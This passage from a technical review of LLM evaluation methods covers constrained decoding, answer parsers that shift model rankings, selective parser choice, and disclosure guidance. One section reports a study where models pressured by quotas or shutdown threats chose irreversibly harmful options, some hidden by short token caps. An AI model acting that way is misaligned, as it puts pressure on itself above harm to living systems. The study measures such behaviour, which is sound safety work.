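Verma reached the opposite conclusion to Lee and colleagues about where the cost comes from. He tested three models on 200 GSM8K problems with five random seeds. In his first run, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% with free text, far below its usual 90% or so, because reasoning mode was on and the replies hit the token cap. With reasoning mode off, the scores (in %) were:

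| Model | JSON enforced | JSON requested | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.2 | 80.5 | 83.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 75.1 | 79.5 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.9 | 95.1 | 90.9 |

Requesting JSON raised the scores of two of the three models. Enforcing it through constrained decoding then lowered all three scores, by 25.3 points for Llama but only 1.2 for Qwen. Verma concludes that the decoder causes the loss, not the request, and that the size of the loss depends on the model. He treats the gpt-oss result as secondary because it was noisier.

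Nguyen and colleagues used eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, ten to solve problems and one to extract answers. They attribute the losses to the prompt and the output format, and report that masking matched or improved accuracy when these stayed the same. On GSM8K with the whole reply in JSON, some of the gains were enormous. Dividing each unmasked score by its parse rate shows where they came from (all figures in %):

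| Model | JSON requested | Parse rate | Accuracy on readable replies | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 42.1 | 58.7 | 71.7 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.6 | 28.5 | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.3 | 96.7 | 88.2 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.7 | 62.6 | 90.6 | 90.9 |

For all four models, the score with enforced JSON is close to the accuracy on the replies that could be parsed without it. Enforcing JSON made the other replies parseable but hardly changed how often the models were right.

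This also explains most of the disagreement over Qwen3-8B. With masking to enforce JSON, it scored 93.9% in Verma's test and 90.9% in Nguyen's. Without masking, the scores were much further apart, at 95.1% and 56.7%. Nguyen and colleagues counted every departure from the requested format as a failure, including ordinary reasoning followed by a JSON object, and JSON inside code fences. If Verma's scorer accepted such replies, there were no failures of this kind for masking to correct.

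Gemma-2-9B's score depends heavily on whether the parser accepts JSON wrapped in code fences. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the model scored 0% when asked for JSON and 86.7% when constrained decoding enforced it. Galeone and colleagues found that the same model wrapped every JSON reply to GSM8K in code fences, and that it scored 88.4% with a more lenient parser. Removing the fences before parsing would probably have worked about as well as constrained decoding. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that rejecting fenced JSON may seem harsh, but add that if a scorer accepts it, the schema must permit it too, or the proof no longer applies.

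The results for Llama are harder to reconcile. Enforcing JSON raised Llama-3-8B's score by 29.7 points in Nguyen's test and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3 in Verma's. The models are different versions, and the studies used different decoding software. When unconstrained, Llama-3.1-8B may have written its working before the JSON object, which the grammar would have prevented. Verma's chapter on the experiment doesn't report parse rates or reply lengths, which could confirm this. An evaluator who wants to know how much masking lowers scores should report both, and score the unmasked replies with a strict parser and a lenient one.

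The prompt should also request the format the software enforces. Galeone and colleagues enforced JSON on GSM8K without asking for it, and Qwen 2.5-7B answered 32.8% of the problems correctly in valid JSON, compared with 74.3% when the prompt asked for JSON without constrained decoding. For Gemma, more than half of the constrained outputs were exact duplicates. Lee and colleagues did not test enforcing a format without requesting it because doing so produces incoherent output.

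### Reasoning models and ecological decisions

Constrained extraction is most useful when a model needs to reason before answering but the evaluator needs a single choice. Northen and Wang (2026), in *Beyond the greenwash*, tested whether models under pressure, such as a quota or a threat of shutdown, protect living systems. They gave each model 40 scenarios at six levels of pressure and measured how often it chose an option that caused irreversible harm.

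The original test limited each choice to 16 tokens. About 95% of the replies from two reasoning models could not be parsed, because the models were still reasoning when they reached the limit. Taking the option with the highest probability instead gave a usable answer for as few as 1% of the items on one model and at most 31% on the other worst-affected models.

Northen and Wang then let the models finish reasoning and asked for the chosen option in a separate call with a schema. If that failed, they asked once more. This made 96–100% of replies readable for every affected model. For models that don't reason at length, the new scores were within about 0.1 of the old ones on a scale from 0 (never harmful) to 1 (always harmful). Two models that had scored 0.00 under the short cap scored 0.173 and 0.136 when they had room to reason, so the short cap had hidden some harmful choices.

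The method didn't work for every model. Three newer open models gave a readable choice on only 45%, 35% and 25% of the items, although no request failed with a server error. Northen and Wang withheld these models' scores because a rate based on so few answers would be a poor measure of the model.

Providers don't always apply a mask when a request asks for structured output. For GLM-4.5-Air, none of the 240 choices came from the call with the schema, and 236 came from the follow-up question. Even with a mask, the object will be incomplete if the reply reaches the token cap before the object ends. In Nguyen's GSM8K tests, only 88.4% of Qwen3.5-2B's JSON replies parsed with the format enforced, probably because the others ran out of tokens.

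### Refusals that become answers

If a schema permits only A, B, C and D, a model has to choose one of them even if it would otherwise have refused, supported two options or pointed out that the question has no right answer. The parse rate is then close to 100% whether or not the model had an answer to give. The same applies to judge models that are forced to give a verdict, and to opinion surveys that leave out a neutral option.

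Nguyen and colleagues show that a mask can make a model give valid answers it would not have chosen itself. They told four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then blocked both words and permitted only alternatives such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Every output was valid, although it followed neither the prompt nor the model's first choice of word. The models still classified 76.0–85.8% of the reviews correctly, compared with 81.6–94.6% without a constraint.

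A constraint can also change an answer that the model has already stated. On the last-letter task, Nguyen and colleagues permitted only answers of exactly four letters. This raised Llama-3-8B's score after free reasoning from 53.6% to 71.0%, while enforcing the JSON format alone had added nothing. Some of the changes were harmless, such as turning "H E N E" into "hene", which a normaliser could also have done. But in one reply the model listed the letters o, y, a and a, then gave "oya" as its final answer. The constrained step returned the correct answer, "oyaa", although a user reading the model's own conclusion would have seen the wrong one.

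An evaluator can add an option such as "no answer" to the schema and tell the model when to use it. If the model reasons freely first, the evaluator can save that reasoning and check how often the constrained answer contradicts it. Where the software exposes probabilities, a Z close to zero is a warning sign, as it is when comparing letter probabilities. The model may have been about to refuse, or it may only have been about to open a code fence, so a person should read some of these cases.

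### Speed and access

Constrained decoding takes extra computation because the software must work out which tokens are permitted at every step. How much this slows generation depends heavily on the software. In Verma's tests on a recent engine, enforcing JSON slowed generation by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27. Galeone and colleagues found that constrained replies took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as replies to a plain prompt, though this could also reflect differences in reply length.

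Geng and colleagues measured the speed of several constrained decoding programs with Llama-3.1-8B on schemas for function calls. The model took about 15 milliseconds per token without a constraint, 6 with Guidance and 30 with Outlines. Guidance was faster than unconstrained generation because it can insert text that the schema fully determines, such as field names, without running the model for each token. Outlines also needed about 3.5 seconds to prepare each schema.

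Where the constraint is applied also affects the number of tokens used. Nguyen and colleagues report that switching to a constrained answer after free reasoning added fewer than 15 tokens per reply, while a second call nearly doubled token use.

Masking has to happen on the provider's servers for most commercial models, so outside evaluators can't apply their own mask and depend on the formats the provider supports. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast offered enforcement only for JSON. Geng and colleagues found that the commercial systems were very reliable on the schemas they accepted, but handled fewer real-world schemas than the open programs on all but one of the datasets.

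An evaluator who compares open and commercial models may therefore be unable to apply the same constraint to all of them. One solution is to let every model reply freely and have a single open model extract the answers under a mask. The same constraint then applies to every extracted answer, but the evaluator still has to check that the open model extracts each model's answer instead of supplying its own.

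## When parsing choices change a ranking, and how to disclose them

Parsing errors can change a ranking when they affect some models more than others. A parser can miss a tenth of every model's correct answers without changing the ranking, but missing a few answers from just one model can reverse it.

### The condition for a change of order

Let a be the percentage of questions a model really answers correctly, and d the points its score loses through scoring errors, minus any points the parser awards by mistake. The measured score is a − d. If model A is better than model B, the measured gap between them is

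(a_A − a_B) − (d_A − d_B)

The order reverses when the better model's extra loss, d_A − d_B, is larger than its true lead, a_A − a_B.

Suppose A answers 80% of the questions correctly and B 77%, and the parser never accepts a wrong answer:

| Correct answers the parser misses | Score of A | Score of B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of each model's | 72.0 | 69.3 | A |
| 5% of A's, none of B's | 76.0 | 77.0 | B |
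| None of A's, 5% of B's | 80.0 | 73.2 | A |

The first parser lowers scores the most but doesn't change the ranking. The second has to miss only 3.75% of A's correct answers to produce a tie, or about 0.6% if the true gap were half a point. The third more than doubles A's lead, which is hard to notice because the better model still ranks first.

A mistake in the answer key tends to affect all models alike, because every model that answers correctly loses the same mark. A parser that depends on a particular phrasing is more likely to change the ranking.

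### Three models and 100 sentences

Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, give a real example from AuditKIT, their evaluation library. Three models labelled the sentiment of 100 sentences. The researchers first compared each whole reply with the key, then used a regular expression to extract the label before comparing. The percentage marked correct was:

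| Model | Whole reply | Extracted label | Points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93 | 93 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90 | 96 | 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 58 | 91 | 33 |

If the extracted labels are right, Qwen leads Llama-3.1-8B by 3 points. Without extraction, Qwen scored 6 points lower and Llama-3.1-8B's score did not change, so Qwen appeared to be 3 points behind.

None of the differences between the models was statistically significant after extraction, so the study doesn't establish that Qwen is better. The result for Llama-2-13B is much clearer. It seemed to be 35 points behind Llama-3.1-8B, but 33 of those points came from how it worded its labels.

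Arora and colleagues kept only the total scores. If they had also kept a score for each sentence, they could have compared the models sentence by sentence, which usually requires less data to detect a real difference.

### A repair that hardly changed the ranking

A much larger extraction failure had little effect on the rankings in BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks described in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026). The researchers tested 15 open models on 21,541 Korean questions and told the models to put each final answer inside `\boxed{}`. Gemma-3-4B almost never did so, and extraction failed on 97.99% of its Korean replies, compared with 13.33% of its English ones.

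The researchers then improved the rules for finding answers outside a box, such as the Korean equivalent of "the correct answer is B", and rescored all the replies. The three models with the largest changes in extraction failures (in %) were:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.99 | 1.14 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 66.77 | 14.81 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 12.64 | 9.28 |

The old and new rankings correlated at 0.99 overall, and at 0.98 or higher for each way of grouping the questions, such as by subject or skill. The failure rate changed greatly for only two models, and a model that starts far behind can gain many points without overtaking many others.

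Two rankings can correlate at 0.99 and still differ in a way that matters to someone choosing a model. If one model in a single ranking of 15 rose two places and the rest kept their order, the correlation would be about 0.99. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* attributes the remaining differences mainly to Gemma-3-4B. The high correlation does support the paper's narrower conclusion that extraction errors are unlikely to be the main reason models rank differently in Korean and English.

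The repair may have been incomplete. The researchers read 160 of the remaining failures, ten per model, and found a valid answer in only two. But ten replies is a small sample for OLMo-3-7B, which still had a failure rate of almost 15%. Another table in the paper lists 43.40% of Gemma-3-4B's Korean replies as having neither a box nor an answer the rules could find. The paper doesn't explain how this fits with the 1.14%. If the higher figure is right, the stable ranking is weaker evidence that extraction didn't matter.

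Rankings are more fragile when many models have similar scores. On a leaderboard of 3,751 models where neighbouring scores were very close, the Math-Verify rescoring moved many models by 200 places or more. Even the order of the three Qwen3 models tested by Jo and colleagues depended on the extraction rule.

### Choosing a parser after seeing the scores

A researcher who can choose among several parsers can also influence the ranking, deliberately or not. Suppose a new model and a baseline are equally good, and three defensible parsers give these hypothetical scores:

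| Parser | New model | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last number | 80 | 82 | −2 |
| Answer phrase | 83 | 81 | +2 |
| Boxed answer | 80 | 80 | 0 |

A researcher who tries all three and reports only the second will claim a gain of 2 points. If the researcher instead compared the new model's best score with a published baseline score of 80, the gain would be 3 points.

If none of the parsers ever accepts a wrong answer, they can only miss correct ones, so the highest score is the closest to the truth. Comparing that score with a baseline's is still unfair if the researcher searched for a better parser only for the new model. On multiple-choice tests, the highest score may be inflated by stray letters that the parser took as answers and that happened to match the key.

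Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, studied a related problem in social science, where researchers use language models to label texts and then test hypotheses on the labels. They separate accidental errors from deliberate ones. Let Φ be the set of reasonable configurations, θ̂(φ) the conclusion reached with configuration φ, and θ* the true conclusion. The risk of an accidental error is the probability of a wrong conclusion when φ is chosen at random:

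Risk = P(θ̂(φ) ≠ θ*), with φ drawn from Φ

A researcher can deliberately reach a wrong conclusion if at least one configuration φ in Φ produces it. Someone who can search many configurations may therefore succeed even when the risk of error is low.

Baumann and colleagues used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the resulting 13 million labels. Labels from the most capable models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and labels from the smallest models did so for about half. By choosing among the tested models and a few prompt wordings, a researcher could find a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect. The researcher could also hide 98.1% of the true effects and reverse the direction of 68.3%.

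The main results come from changing models and prompts, so these figures do not measure the effect of parsing, even though the definition of Φ includes the way outputs are mapped to labels. Changing only the parser on frozen outputs gives a researcher much less freedom. The conclusions also come from significance tests rather than benchmark scores. Still, errors were most common near the threshold for significance, where the error rate approached 70%. Rankings have a close parallel, since a small scoring error matters most when two models are nearly tied.

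Human labels gave the best protection against false positives. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers combined human and model labels without a statistical correction. Corrections reduced false positives but could raise the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Baumann and colleagues also recommend registering the configuration in advance and reporting every combination tested, because readers can hardly tell afterwards whether someone tried configurations until one gave the result they wanted.

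### Reporting every reasonable combination

In a multiverse analysis, researchers report the result under every reasonable combination of choices. Three extractors, two normalisation rules and three treatments of missing answers would give 18 scores for each model. If the replies are stored, the evaluator can compute all of these scores without calling the model again, then publish the range of scores and the number of combinations in which each model leads.

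If model A leads in 15 of the 18 combinations, that doesn't mean it has an 83% chance of being better, because the combinations share many errors and the evaluator chose which to include. A broken parser would also widen the range needlessly, so the evaluator should first check every parser against hand-labelled replies.

*Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) applies multiverse analysis to computational social science, with the choices registered in advance. In one case, it reruns a text analysis by Birkenmaier and Lechner and records which combinations of choices still give a clear effect in the original direction. Technical failures were much more common than published work suggests. XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned for the task, failed completely in 36 cases because of poor training settings. Among the language models used without task-specific training, only Gemma 3 consistently kept its failure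 rate below 1%.

In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared options for eight aspects of a benchmark evaluation, including the task format and the number of worked examples. They tested these options on copies of models saved during training and looked for set-ups in which scores rose as training progressed, differed from random guessing and ranked the copies consistently. Using several prompts consistently helped, but the best task format depended on the size of the model.

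This approach selects a set-up by how well it measures progress, so a researcher has less room to choose the one that favours a particular model. It can still miss a parsing error that stays the same throughout training. If a parser always misses a tenth of one model's correct answers, that model's scores can rise steadily and rank its saved copies correctly, but they will be too low when compared with another model's.

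### What a reader needs in order to check a score

To reproduce a score from stored replies, a reader needs the extractor's code and version, the normalisation rules and how missing answers were scored. Readers can also use each model's parse rate to check whether missing answers could change the ranking. If model A leads model B by 3 points when missing answers count as wrong, those answers could put B ahead only if B's parse rate is below 97%. The parser may also have misread some replies, and the parse rate doesn't count these errors.

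A reader who has the raw outputs can find parsing errors by running a second parser and reading the replies on which the two disagree. If they disagree on 40 of 1,000 replies, one person can read all 40, and switching parsers can change the score by at most 4 percentage points. But both parsers may make the same mistake, so the hand-labelled sample should also include replies on which they agree.

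The sample has to be large enough for the comparison. If a parser misreads 5% of a model's replies, a random sample of 100 gives an estimate with a standard error of about 2.2 points. A sample of that size would be enough to detect a failure like the one with Llama-2-13B, but not to rank two models that are 1 point apart.

### How the published guidance compares

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge" and describes the guide as voluntary.

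NAAIMES, an international network for AI measurement with nine countries and the European Union as members, built on that draft. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more specific advice to outside evaluators. The table compares it with the rules for answer extraction in Verma's book and the general advice from Biderman and colleagues:

| Item | Verma | Biderman and colleagues | NAAIMES |
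|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | Name and version, or exact rule | Full evaluation code and its version | Code version and scoring settings |
| Normalisation | Rules for commas, signs, decimals, units and percentages | Included in the code | Included in the scoring settings |
| Parse rate per model | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed, but evaluators should track formatting errors and refusals |
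| Missing answers | State how they are treated | Not listed | Not listed |
| Raw outputs | Not listed | Publish them | Keep full logs |
| Human check | Hand-labelled sample | Read a small batch before the full run | Compare scores with human judgements on a representative sample |
| Rejected alternatives | Not listed | Disclose the amount of prompt engineering | Record the settings tried, and the reasons for the final choice |

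Verma also asks evaluators to report what the extractor does when a reply contains several possible answers. None of the three lists includes each model's parse rate, although this is one of the easiest ways to spot a parser that works better for some models than others. NAAIMES says that evaluators should score every model by the same criteria, even if they adapt the prompts to get the best performance from each. But using the same rule for every model does not guarantee equal errors. When AuditKIT applied the same scoring to three models, one lost 33 points and another lost none.

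Biderman and colleagues want evaluators to publish model outputs so that others, including researchers who can't afford to run the models, can check and recalculate the scores. Published outputs also remain available after a company withdraws a model. When OpenAI withdrew code-davinci-002 in January 2024, hundreds of studies, if not more, became impossible to reproduce. Printing the prompts in a paper is not enough, because the printed versions are often incorrect or tidied up for readers.

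Publishing a model's full replies could put test questions into the training data of future models, because replies often repeat the questions. NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. An evaluator with a private test could publish the extracted answers and marks, and give an independent auditor access to the full replies.

To guard against selective choices, NAAIMES also tells evaluators to develop prompts and other settings on one part of the data and report results only on another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. An evaluator could write the extraction rules using the first part and freeze them before scoring the second.

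Scoring on fewer problems makes the final score less precise. On GSM8K, keeping 20% to 30% of the 1,319 problems for scoring would leave about 264 to 396, and the standard error of a 90% score would rise from 0.8 points to between 1.5 and 1.8. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator could instead develop the parser on replies to a similar benchmark. The replies used for tuning should come from several models, since a parser written for one model may fail on another.

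Another recommendation is to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This can reveal bugs, but the published scores may themselves be affected by parsing errors. An evaluator who keeps changing the parser until the scores match may reproduce those errors.

### How far current practice falls short

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, checking for basic settings needed to repeat an evaluation, such as the temperature, token limit and prompt template. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where both a developer and an outside evaluator reported a result, the outside evaluator supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developer supplied none.

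The audit used public records collected in a shared format, so some of the missing settings may appear in a paper but not in its record. The audit did not check for the extractor, so it doesn't show how often evaluators disclose that setting.

Independent checks are also rare. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, the results came from only one party. When several organisations reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Reuel and colleagues do not separate the effect of parsing from that of prompts and other settings, and readers can't do so without the raw outputs.

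Even published code may not identify the parser completely. Verma cites a survey by Pape and colleagues of 9,018 papers that ran language models locally. A third of the code repositories released with those papers did not specify their software dependencies. If the extractor or answer checker comes from a separate library, a reader who runs the code later may get a different version and therefore a different score.
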